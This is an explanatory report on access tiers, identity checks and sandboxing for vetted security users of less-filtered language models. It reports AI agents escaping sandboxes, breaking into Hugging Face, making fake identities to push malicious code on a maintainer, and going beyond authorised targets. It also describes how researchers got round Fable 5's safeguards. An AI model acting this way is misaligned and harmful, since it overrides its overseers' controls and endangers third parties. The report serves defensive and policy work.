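# Sandboxing and access control for giving vetted users language models without content filters

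## What an unrestricted model is, and what must replace its filters

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. Developers normally release these models with content safeguards, which make a model decline a dangerous request or cut off its answer. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, relaxed some of those safeguards for vetted users, meaning people and organisations, mostly in computer security, whose identity and purpose the company has checked. An unrestricted model is one that a provider serves with its content safeguards reduced or removed. The name is loose, because nearly every such model keeps some safeguards, and it matters which ones are off. Other controls must now prevent, or at least limit, whatever the missing safeguards used to stop.

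The programmes exist because the text of a request doesn't always show whether its purpose is legitimate. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its systems and explain how, might ask a model for a working exploit (code that turns a software flaw into unauthorised access) against one version of a mail server. A criminal can send the same request, word for word. A filter that checks only the text must treat both people alike, so it either obstructs the tester or helps the criminal. The same problem arises with much milder requests, such as "Find vulnerabilities in my code", the example in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which someone could send in order to fix the code or to attack it.

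The rest of the conversation can't settle whether a user's purpose is legitimate, because the user writes that too, as Wybitul (2025) points out in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, and an adversary can make up a job and a client. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) rejects bans on whole topics and instead proposes judging each prompt along several dimensions that bear on the balance between attack and defence. That should help with the many requests that differ in content, but it can't distinguish an attacker's request from a defender's when the two are identical.

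Anthropic has been fairly open that it would rather block some legitimate security work than let misuse through. The filters on Claude Fable 5, a model it released to the general public in June 2026, sort security requests into four categories that run from prohibited to benign. Penetration testing and exploit development fall into "high-risk dual use". Anthropic grants that security professionals do this work every day, and that its legitimacy depends on who is doing it and under what authorisation. It still expected to block such work in Fable 5, even for legitimate testers, until it had better ways to limit access to known good actors. By August, many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

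The alternative is to let the answer depend on who is asking. *Structured access* (2022) described an emerging practice in which developers offer controlled, arm's-length use of AI systems instead of releasing them openly, and prevent users from undoing the restrictions. Wybitul added verified credentials, so that a model refuses sensitive requests by default but opens particular categories to people who can prove they hold, for example, a biosafety certification. The first large programmes were in computer security. OpenAI began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, and on 14 April its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. By November, OpenAI and Anthropic both had programmes with several levels of access, and Google had launched its Gemini 4 Argon model to vetted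 defenders first, as Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*.

### The usual safeguards

Refusal training changes the model itself. After the main training, the developer trains the model further to decline harmful requests. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call this safety post-training in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy. They note that the resulting model also has to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a safeguard. The training gives the model a strong tendency to refuse harmful requests, but it sometimes still complies.

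A blocking classifier is a separate model, usually smaller than the main one, that reads inputs and outputs in real time and stops prohibited content. Because it is separate, a provider can loosen it for one customer without changing it for others. Classifiers miss some harmful requests and block some benign ones, and the developer has to choose which error to favour. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", in which the company sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably benign so that fewer harmful ones get through. After researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases but also causes more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging.

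Account enforcement is slower. The provider reviews how an account has been used and restricts or closes it if the pattern suggests abuse. Shah and colleagues mention restricting users who often trigger safety monitors. Because enforcement is based on a customer's conduct over time, a provider can keep it while reducing refusals and loosening classifiers. It matters more for vetted users, because a provider that has agreed to answer dangerous questions learns less from the fact that someone asked one.

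### Four meanings of "unrestricted"

People use the word for at least four different arrangements, and they carry quite different risks.

The mildest way to lift restrictions is to relax the safeguards for one account without changing the model. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and at launch only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive work. The company has since extended the approach to other models. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, approval adjusts the cyber safeguards according to the customer's level of access but doesn't change those for other fields, such as biology. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data are prohibited at every level. Approved users may still meet refusals and classifier blocks on work that their approval covers.

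A provider can also train a variant to refuse less. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that the company says "lowers the refusal boundary for legitimate cybersecurity work". The same training added skills, including analyzing compiled programs without their source code. A variant may therefore be more capable as well as more permissive, and someone who assesses it as the ordinary model without its filter will underestimate it.

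Extra training can also add restraint. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber, released in November 2026, to attack only the targets a researcher has authorised. Riley reports a test that surrounded a hard task with weak systems outside the permitted scope. The model went outside that scope in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. With safety instructions added, the observed rate fell to zero. Without them, 0.07% is still about one run in 1,400, and a busy security team could do that many runs.

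A helpful-only model goes much further. It lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, so its refusals are missing in every field, not just security. It is best suited to testing. Shah and colleagues describe evaluations with no mitigations in place, which establish whether a model can cause severe harm at all, and refusals would make that harder to measure.

Finally, some models have downloadable weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer and retrain it until it stops refusing requests. When they run it themselves, no provider can screen their requests with a classifier, check their identity or close their account. Downloading a model does not by itself make it unrestricted, and defenders have good uses for downloadable models. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library*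 (2026) reports that when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face used a Chinese model on its own machines to help with its response.

Vetted users receive an account with relaxed safeguards, a variant trained for security work, or both. For example, OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, lists standard safeguards, "reduced refusals" or no access for each model and level of access. The list does not include a helpful-only model. "Reduced refusals" describes what the customer will notice, but does not specify whether OpenAI has changed the model, the classifier or both. Outside testers can get more access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates models, can have developers' cyber classifiers turned off entirely, a configuration that AISI's *Incident Report* describes as not commercially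 available.

### Where the danger comes from

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the security risks of agents by source. User misuse is when someone directs the agent to do something harmful, out of malice or carelessness. Model misbehaviour is when the agent does something harmful that no one asked for. Outside attackers reach the agent through its tools, files or network connection.

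Shah and colleagues define these terms more narrowly. They count harm as "misuse" only if the user intends it and as "misalignment" only if the system knowingly causes it, and they put the system's honest errors in a separate class of mistakes. Those distinctions matter for training a better model. The looser grouping is more useful for containment, because a barrier blocks an action in the same way whether or not the harm is intended.

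Vetting can keep out many malicious users, but it does little about careless ones and nothing about a model that acts in ways an honest user didn't intend. Anthropic has seen its own models escape a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) to finish a task, and observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. In the Hugging Face case, the user was OpenAI, which was running an internal test. OpenAI writes that its models "circumvented controls intended to isolate them from the internet". A few months later, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* named both malicious actors and AI systems that act beyond their intended boundaries as dangers.

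Outside attackers are a particular worry in security work. They typically use prompt injection, planting instructions in a web page or file that the model follows as if they came from its user. A vetted defender analysing malware gives the model files that an attacker wrote, and so exposes it to hostile input far more often than an office worker summarising meetings does.

A provider that lifts its blocking classifiers for a trustworthy user removes a check on the model as well as on the user. OpenAI ran the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in without its production classifiers, which it says are meant to prevent models from pursuing high-risk cyber activity.

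Containment can replace that check. Anthropic divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage one could do. Refusal training and classifiers reduce the likelihood. Isolation and network restrictions limit the blast radius, the most damage a failure could do given what the system can reach. In April 2026 the company judged the blast radius of one model, Claude Mythos Preview, too high for release.

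### Harm through actions and harm through information

A limit on what the system can reach helps with one kind of harm and hardly at all with another.

Harm through actions is damage done by code or tool calls that the model executes. In July 2026 AISI was running agents on a security exercise with open internet access and the developers' cyber classifiers turned off. One agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created false online identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. A human maintainer caught the code and refused. An identity check would not have prevented the attempt, since the user was a government institute entitled to run the test. A network rule that let the agent reach only the exercise would have blocked the submission before any maintainer saw it.

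Harm through information is damage that a person does later using what the model wrote. The Amazon researchers who got round Fable 5's safeguards had the model identify several vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Producing that text damaged nothing, but a criminal could have used it later to attack machines outside the sandbox. It would have given an attacker little help, because every other model that Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration. If only the strongest models could find a flaw, the answer itself would be dangerous, and a person can copy an answer out of even the best-isolated environment. The remaining defences are the choice of user, the classifiers that the provider has left on, and the chance of noticing a pattern in the records.

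### The path of one request

The controls are easier to tell apart if we follow the route a request takes. Suppose the penetration tester from earlier, now an approved user, wants to know whether a flaw in a client's test server can actually be exploited.

The provider checks the tester's identity before granting access. Anthropic requires photo identification from individuals, and registration details as well from organisations. The provider then assigns the account an access tier, a named level of permission that sets which safeguards are lifted, for whom and on what conditions. The tester's requests go to the model server, the machines that hold the weights. The controls there are account authentication, any blocking classifiers the tier leaves on, and protection of the weights against theft. Riley notes that GPT-6 Cyber also requires requests through OpenAI's API to come from approved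 networks by default.

The model only produces text and cannot run anything by itself. Some of that text is a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command or open a file. A program called the agent loop passes these requests to the tools and returns the results to the model. Permissions at this point control which tools and actions the model can use. Commands run in a sandbox, which limits what running code can read, change or reach. The sandbox may be a microVM, a small virtual machine that starts up for a single job and has its own kernel (the core of an operating system).

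To test the client's server, the code has to send traffic out through a network proxy, which restricts outbound connections (egress control). The proxy usually does this with an allowlist, permitting only the destinations on it. For this job, the list should hold the client's test server and very little else. The result goes back through the loop to the model, which may output another command, and the cycle can repeat many times before the tester reads an answer.

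The model server logs prompts and outputs, the loop logs tool calls, and the proxy logs connections. Monitoring depends on these logs, so Anthropic makes data retention a condition of its programme. Organisations with an exemption can have zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing them.

How much of this path the provider controls depends on the product. When Claude runs code inside the claude.ai chat service, the whole operation stays on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs on the user's machine and can work with the user's files, command line and network. The customer then largely controls the loop, the sandbox and the proxy, while the provider still controls the identity check, the tier, the model server and its own logs. The provider relies on the customer for the rest. An organisation that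 applies to Anthropic for offensive testing must attest that it has outbound network controls, background checks and devices under its own control.

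## Checking who the user is

A provider vetting an applicant may try to establish who the person is, which organisation they belong to, whether they are competent, whether they have permission to work on a given target, and whether they can keep the access secure. Establishing one of these does not establish the others. For example, a skilled tester with a genuine passport may not have permission to test a particular bank's servers. The bank can authorise tests of its own servers, but it may let its staff share one password.

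### Five facts about an applicant

A user's identity is the easiest thing to check. Anthropic requires an original government photo ID and, in some cases, a live selfie from the applicant's phone, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. It rejects photocopies, digital IDs and employee badges. OpenAI also checks a government ID. It runs know-your-customer checks, like those banks run on new customers, and considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Both companies use an outside firm, Persona.

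Identity checks can stop someone who uses a forged document or someone else's. OpenAI lists altered IDs and selfies that don't match the photo among the common reasons for failure. The checks do little to stop someone from verifying their own identity and then handing the account to a friend. The provider can also make mistakes. OpenAI found a fault in its verification of individuals, withdrew access from the affected accounts and told their owners to apply again.

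To establish affiliation, Anthropic asks for an organisation's legal name, address and registration number, and expects the applicant to use the organisation's email domain where it has one. A public register can confirm that a company exists, but not who is using the model. An industry analyst made this point to IT Brew (2025) about an earlier OpenAI scheme, which verified organisations but not their individual users. Affiliation also becomes out of date when someone changes jobs. OpenAI therefore requires customers to report any material change to the information in their application.

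Evidence of competence matters most for Red Team Access, Anthropic's tier for offensive testing. A testing firm can qualify with an accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without either can offer at least two testers with certificates such as OSCP, plus a redacted test report, a redacted statement of work or a client reference from the past year. A redacted report is fairly weak evidence, because a reviewer who can't see the client's name can't ask the client about it. A firm may also keep its approval after its certified testers leave. Competence doesn't show good intentions either, since a capable criminal could pass the same exam.

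Authorisation to test a system is the hardest fact to check and the quickest to expire. A contract might cover one server for two weeks and exclude the database behind it. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. OpenAI relies on users to test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. In practice, the provider judges whether an organisation usually gets permission and trusts that it has done so for any particular job.

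An applicant's ability to keep the access secure depends on measures such as login protection, company-controlled devices and background checks on staff. A provider can verify some of these itself but has to take the applicant's word for the rest.

### Evidence, promises and enforced rules

Anthropic tells applicants to link to sources that its reviewers can check independently, such as a public registry or the certificate issuer's website. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The standard for security controls is lower, because the organisation only has to attest that it has them. An applicant for Red Team Access attests to background checks, network controls and phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication (a login that needs more than a password). An organisation could lose its access if a false attestation were discovered, but a dishonest or careless applicant can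 still attest to controls it doesn't have.

A control works better when the provider's own systems enforce it. Anthropic's restrictions on API keys are an example. An API key is a long string that a program uses in place of a login, and anyone who copies it can use it. Until 15 December 2026, workspaces with Defense Access, Anthropic's lowest tier, can use only keys that expire within seven days. After that date they can't use keys at all, a rule that already applies in the higher tiers. Anthropic also limits the number of users. Red Team Access allows up to 75, and an organisation that exceeds its limit loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

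Since 1 October, OpenAI has required individuals to use a physical security key to keep their access. When a user registers a key, it sends signed information about the key's model, which OpenAI verifies, so the company doesn't have to rely on the user to say what kind of key it is. OpenAI has no equivalent way to verify background checks, which happen inside the customer's organisation.

Early vetting seems to have been thin. In April 2026, when Anthropic's programme had only one access level, a security practitioner was approved a few days after registering. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, writes that the process "wasn't exactly robust" and that Claude then wrote ransomware, which the approval had excluded. This is one person's experience, and Anthropic has since introduced three tiers, with stricter requirements at the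 top. It now aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand is slowing Red Team reviews.

Helton compares the programme to the rules for banks, which must identify each customer, learn their normal activity, and apply extra scrutiny to risky customers. A bank completes only the identification when the account opens, and learns the rest by watching what the customer does.

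### The case for refusing by default

Wybitul makes the most explicit argument for tying answers to credentials. The main example is a biology question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it, but so might someone who wants to help a virus evade the immune system.

The argument for checking who the user is assumes that the content of a request with both legitimate and harmful uses isn't enough to decide whether to allow it, because a penetration tester and a criminal may ask for the same thing. Removing the knowledge from the model doesn't solve this, because legitimate users such as vaccine researchers would lose it too.

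Another premise is that verified context about a user is harder to fake than a prompt, because an institutional affiliation or government certificate has to come from someone else. Wybitul expects ordinary ID checks mainly to deter misuse and give investigators a record after an incident, and would reserve the riskiest categories for people with a certificate in the relevant field.

Wybitul concludes from these premises that a system should refuse grey-zone requests by default. This mainly helps against decomposition attacks, in which an attacker splits a harmful task into questions that each look innocent. A filter that checks each question separately lets them all through. If the system refuses such questions to anyone without the right credential, clever wording no longer helps and the attacker has to obtain the credential. But this holds only for questions in a restricted category. Wybitul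 concedes that some harmful knowledge may break down into pieces that are all indispensable for harmless work, which a provider can't restrict without obstructing everybody.

In the proposed system, experts sort sensitive topics into categories and choose a form of verification for each. In the biology example, basic knowledge is open to all, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an ID check, and information on viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate. A classifier assigns each answer to a category, and the system looks up the user's credentials. It can then release the answer, log the exchange more closely, or refuse and name the verification that the user lacks. Any errors the classifier makes carry over into these decisions.

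Wybitul puts the cost of an ID check at under $2 per user, although the price list cited for one such service starts at $2. Either way, the check is probably much cheaper than having someone read a testing firm's reports. To estimate the inconvenience, Wybitul calculates that a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries, while one set of Anthropic's classifiers wrongly refuses about 0.5%. The 0.85% comes from a keyword search over the topics of a million conversations on the Free and Pro plans of Claude.ai. The search leaves out companies that use the model through the API, and some of the keywords, such as "neuro", would catch unrelated conversations.

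I would not carry that figure over to computer security, where the grey zone runs into ordinary programming.

 

Helton first encountered Anthropic's new filters after asking Claude about configuration options for Git, a tool most programmers use every day. Requiring verification for anything resembling a question about software flaws would affect many people with no interest in hacking.

The framework is an untested proposal, as Wybitul says, and nobody had validated any of the suggested ways of sorting answers into risk categories. Present programmes adopt only the half that asks for verification where the provider would otherwise refuse, which is roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic offer security professionals. This leaves legitimate users no worse off, because they can still accept the refusal. The protection against decomposition attacks comes from the other half, which burdens honest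 users by requiring verification for answers they can now get without it. Security also has no close counterpart to a government biosafety certificate. OSCP certification is evidence of skill but doesn't license anyone to attack anything, which may be why Anthropic asks for several kinds of evidence at once.

### An insider, a thief and a researcher abroad

OpenAI doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse, and tells applicants so in *Request Daybreak Access*. Three cases show where they give out.

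Suppose an employee of an approved testing firm decides to rob one of its clients. The provider has correctly established that her passport and certificates are genuine and that her employer has a contract to test the client's systems. A background check might have turned up an earlier conviction, but it can't reveal a plan she hasn't made yet. Anthropic's limit on users reduces the number of people who could do this, and the firm can add only members of the team named in its application. OpenAI makes the customer responsible for everything that happens under its credentials, requires it to report suspected misuse immediately, and lifts the usual limits on the customer's liability. These terms give the employer a strong reason to watch its staff, but they won't stop the first theft, so the provider has to rely on monitoring.

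Even if the provider has vetted an account's owner correctly, someone else could steal the account and use it. A physical security key helps a good deal. Its secret never leaves the device, so a thief who tricks the owner into revealing a password still can't log in. OpenAI doesn't accept a passkey on a phone or in a password manager as a substitute. Its support staff can't reset the login, so a thief can't get in by posing as a locked-out customer. Recovering an account with a saved recovery key involves a 48-hour wait. The security key protects only the login, so malicious software on a computer where the owner has already logged in could still misuse the session. GPT-6 Cyber is restricted to approved networks, so a thief with a copied API key would also need access to the customer's network.

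An outsider might also get access without going through a customer. In April 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's systems, but it did not confirm that anyone had got in (Fortune, 2026). Checks on customers would not prevent access by this route, so contractors also need vetting and secure systems.

The researcher has the reverse problem, because she is honest but can't prove it. Say she works alone, finds flaws in hospital software, and lives in a country whose certificates no provider recognises. Anthropic's Defense Access should suit her reasonably well, since it accepts individuals, takes photo IDs from most countries and doesn't require a certificate. Red Team Access is open only to organisations. If she founded a testing firm, it could use a recent CVE credit in its name as evidence, which she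 could earn by finding a flaw, wherever she lives. Without that credit, the firm would need a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers.

OpenAI might turn her away regardless of her record, because Daybreak isn't available in every region. Wybitul anticipated this and suggested that providers work with regional authorities and approve people manually in the meantime. OpenAI's support staff currently can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. People who already have access can also fail verification. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user reports having had access since April. The user's work email address didn't qualify for the new login protection, so support staff suggested a personal one. The new account then failed verification, even though the user had completed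 Persona's identity check.

### Who decides

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own users. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and by early June Anthropic had expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. Axios notes that selective access also lets the companies make money from models with dangerous abilities. OpenAI has an awkward conflict of interest, because it sells Daybreak as a suite of security products and also decides which other security firms may use its most capable models.

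The US government had its own reasons to get involved. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing on 11 June that, according to the head of the National Security Agency, Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that a US official later confirmed the model had found vulnerabilities in such systems.

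On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on the most capable models. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, it provided for a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government early access and work with it to choose "trusted partners". The order ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and directed Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for all customers.

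Nationality is a poor substitute for the five facts. The directive excluded a British bank's security team but not an American criminal. Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* that the directive also undercut the administration's efforts to export American AI. More than 100 security experts and executives asked the government to lift it. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and warned against taking good tools from defenders while adversaries advance. According to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found no risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, don't also pose. The signatories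 had an interest in getting the tools back, as did Anthropic, whose own comparison of models supported the same conclusion. However, the government published little to rebut their claims.

On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers at the administration's request. The government was now involved in choosing users for a model that still had its safeguards on. Press reports described the customers as approved by the administration, while OpenAI more mildly called them partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI also said that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. Representative Lori Trahan complained that officials were deciding company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight", as quoted in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

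The restrictions were short-lived. The government let a small group of defenders use Mythos 5 again that same day and soon restored access to Fable 5. On 8 July it cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. The dispute over the government's authority continued. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) cited an unnamed source who said future rollouts would need explicit government approval of each partner. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said the companies decide timing and scope.

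The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the arrangement is voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but wants Congress to set the terms, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts. Some of this criticism applies to the companies too, since OpenAI doesn't explain its decisions to the applicants it rejects either. Those applicants can still try Anthropic, though, while a government directive can take a model away from everyone.

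The White House finalised its framework for testing AI models in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) argues that the secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules, while open-source developers were mostly absent from the preview. In September, companies were still seeking "trusted partner" status without knowing how membership worked, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*.

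OpenAI and Anthropic take the applications and run the checks for their own security programmes. OpenAI reviews requests for Daybreak before it enables access. Anthropic describes a government role only for Specialized Access, the tier for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It reviews every applicant for that tier with the US government.

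## What each access tier unlocks, and on what conditions

Once a provider has established who an applicant is, it assigns them an access tier, a preset group of rules for everyone in the same position. The tier relaxes certain safeguards and specifies which activities the user may carry out, which models they may use for them, and which security duties they accept in return. For example, a malware analyst might be allowed to use several models to take apart captured ransomware, provided they log in with a hardware key, while the filter on writing new attacks stays on.

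Until October 2026, Anthropic gave every vetted user roughly the same broad permission. Separate tiers follow the computer security principle of least privilege, under which people and programs get only the access their work needs. If a thief takes over a malware analyst's account, the thief gets help with malware analysis but not with breaking into a bank's systems. Anthropic tells customers to apply the principle inside their own organisations. It recommends its highest tier only for the few people whose work the tier below still blocks, and no grant for staff who don't do security work. However, each additional boundary between tiers can also block legitimate work.

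Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that access should narrow as a system's capability, autonomy and potential for harm rise. They sort AI systems into tiers, placing each system in the highest tier that any one measure indicates. An agent that can act for long periods on delegated authority would therefore move to a higher tier even if it scored no better on tests than a chatbot. Under their proposal, regulators or a standards body would set the boundaries between tiers. The current programmes mainly sort users, and the developers set the boundaries, although the US government helps Anthropic review applicants for its top tier.

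### Categories, classifiers and tuned models

A provider can loosen safeguards by kind of content, by account, or by serving a different model.

The kind of content requested determines whether a tier can unlock it at all. According to Cycode, a security company in Anthropic's programme, Anthropic can lift its block on high-risk dual-use work for approved customers but makes no exceptions for prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. Some requests fall close to the line between the two, such as when a defender wants imitation ransomware to test whether the company's alarms go off.

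Anthropic's tiers mostly work by changing the classifiers for particular customers. Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 share an underlying model, as their predecessors did, so comparing their scores shows what the looser safeguards add. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 75.3% for Mythos and 74.6% for Fable on a test of scientific work by agents, and attributes the difference to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. Customers therefore gain little from the looser version for most scientific work, and the benefit is concentrated in the restricted fields. Loosening a classifier also leaves the model's trained refusals in place, so the model may still refuse an approved user's request after the classifier allows it.

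A provider can deal with those refusals by tuning a separate model. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the company trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive on security tasks and didn't expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every security test. Because the permissiveness is part of the model, anyone who gains access to the model gets it too, so the provider has to control access to the whole model. The provider also has another model to test and eventually retire.

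When a request is blocked, users without an access tier can still get an answer from a weaker model. Axios reported that when Anthropic released Fable 5, the system sent people who asked about certain security and biology topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic first released Claude Mythos Preview to a closed group through Project Glasswing, announced on 7 April 2026. The group comprised 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Members could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). It chose members largely for the importance of their software. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. Anthropic acknowledged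 in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of the model's security skills.

Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes a separate scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, which was free, took applications and covered the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. Approval lifted the default block on basic penetration testing, red teaming (simulated attacks on an organisation) and bug bounty work (finding flaws for a reward), according to Anthropic's 2 September letter to a successful applicant, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026).

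On 6 October Anthropic split the programme into three tiers and added the Mythos models to it. Glasswing members move to the highest tier, Specialized Access. Existing members of either scheme keep their old terms for the models they already used, but a new applicant who wants to do penetration testing now needs Red Team Access. The terms in December 2026 are as follows.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
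|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, building detection tools, confirming and ranking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming, developing exploits and offensive tools | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
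| Seat limit | None by default; an individual's approval covers one person | 75 | 25 |
| Controls the organisation must attest to | Multi-factor authentication, which must resist phishing from 15 December 2026 | Phishing-resistant authentication, company-domain accounts, company-controlled devices, outbound network controls, background checks | The Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
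| API keys | Replaced at least every seven days; no static or long-lived keys from 15 December 2026 | Replaced at least every seven days; turned off in Claude Console | Replaced at least every seven days; turned off in Claude Console |
| Banned activities | Mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, any request with stated malicious intent | The same | The same |

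All three tiers offer the same models, including Mythos 5.2, so an independent bug hunter with Defense Access can use the same model as a team testing a power grid, but with tighter safeguards. The other bans are more useful than the ban on stated malicious intent because they apply whatever reason the user gives, while the intent ban will catch only people who state their intent.

According to the October version of its terms, Anthropic also weighs whether someone could divert an organisation's access or a government could compel the organisation to hand it over. The company is more cautious with applicants whose main customers are military, intelligence or law-enforcement bodies, even if the applicants have passed every identity check.

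### Workspaces, roles and short-lived credentials

Approval covers one Anthropic organisation, meaning one customer account with its own administrators. A company with several accounts has to apply for each. On most products, an administrator must also assign the approval to someone before it takes effect.

In Claude Console, where developers manage their use of the API, the administrator assigns a tier to a workspace, a separate area with its own members. The default workspace can't have a tier, so a careless setting can't give the whole company access. On Enterprise plans, the administrator attaches the grant to a custom role, and the built-in roles don't include it. On Team plans, which smaller customers use, access applies to every user. Least privilege is therefore weakest on Team plans, but they can get only Defense Access.

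Tying safeguards to a workspace makes the credential that opens the workspace more valuable. If a developer pastes an API key into a program and later publishes the code by mistake, whoever finds the key gets the developer's tier and skips the identity check. A shared key also defeats the seat limit, since 200 people using it look like one customer program. Replacing keys every week limits how long a thief can use a stolen one, but a week is enough time to develop an exploit.

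Anthropic's preferred replacement for permanent keys is Workload Identity Federation. The customer's identity provider, the system that already authenticates its staff and programs, confirms the identity of the program requesting access to Claude. The program then receives a short-lived credential with limited permissions, so developers never handle a permanent key, according to Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). A copied credential soon stops working, but an attacker who controls the machine could probably keep requesting new ones, so the customer still has to secure the machine.

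### OpenAI's path to Daybreak

OpenAI started with a broader group of users and later added higher access tiers. The February 2026 pilot of Trusted Access for Cyber verified individuals automatically and gave organisations limited access to more permissive models through partnerships, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI still prohibited stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing. In April it added tiers and reserved GPT-5.4-Cyber for the highest. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic, which was then giving Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations.

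By May, OpenAI offered three levels of access. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Approved defenders could use the same model with fewer classifier blocks, for work such as analysing malware and checking that a fix worked. A smaller group could preview GPT-5.5-Cyber for penetration testing and red teaming. For defenders with Trusted Access, OpenAI's safeguards still blocked credential theft, evading detection, maintaining access to a hacked system, deploying malware and attacking third parties.

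OpenAI published an example of how the levels differ. When it asked for code demonstrating a publicly known flaw, standard GPT-5.5 either triggered a block or offered safer ways to check for the problem. With Trusted Access, the model wrote the demonstration and a deliberately vulnerable server to run it on. When OpenAI then asked for a test against a live server, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declined, while GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program for the attack and tested it locally. The published request identifies the server only by a placeholder web address and includes no evidence that its owner has agreed. At that level, much of the protection that refusals provided before has to come from the customer's promise to test only authorised systems.

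The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI varies the models as well as the safeguards.

| Model | No Daybreak approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
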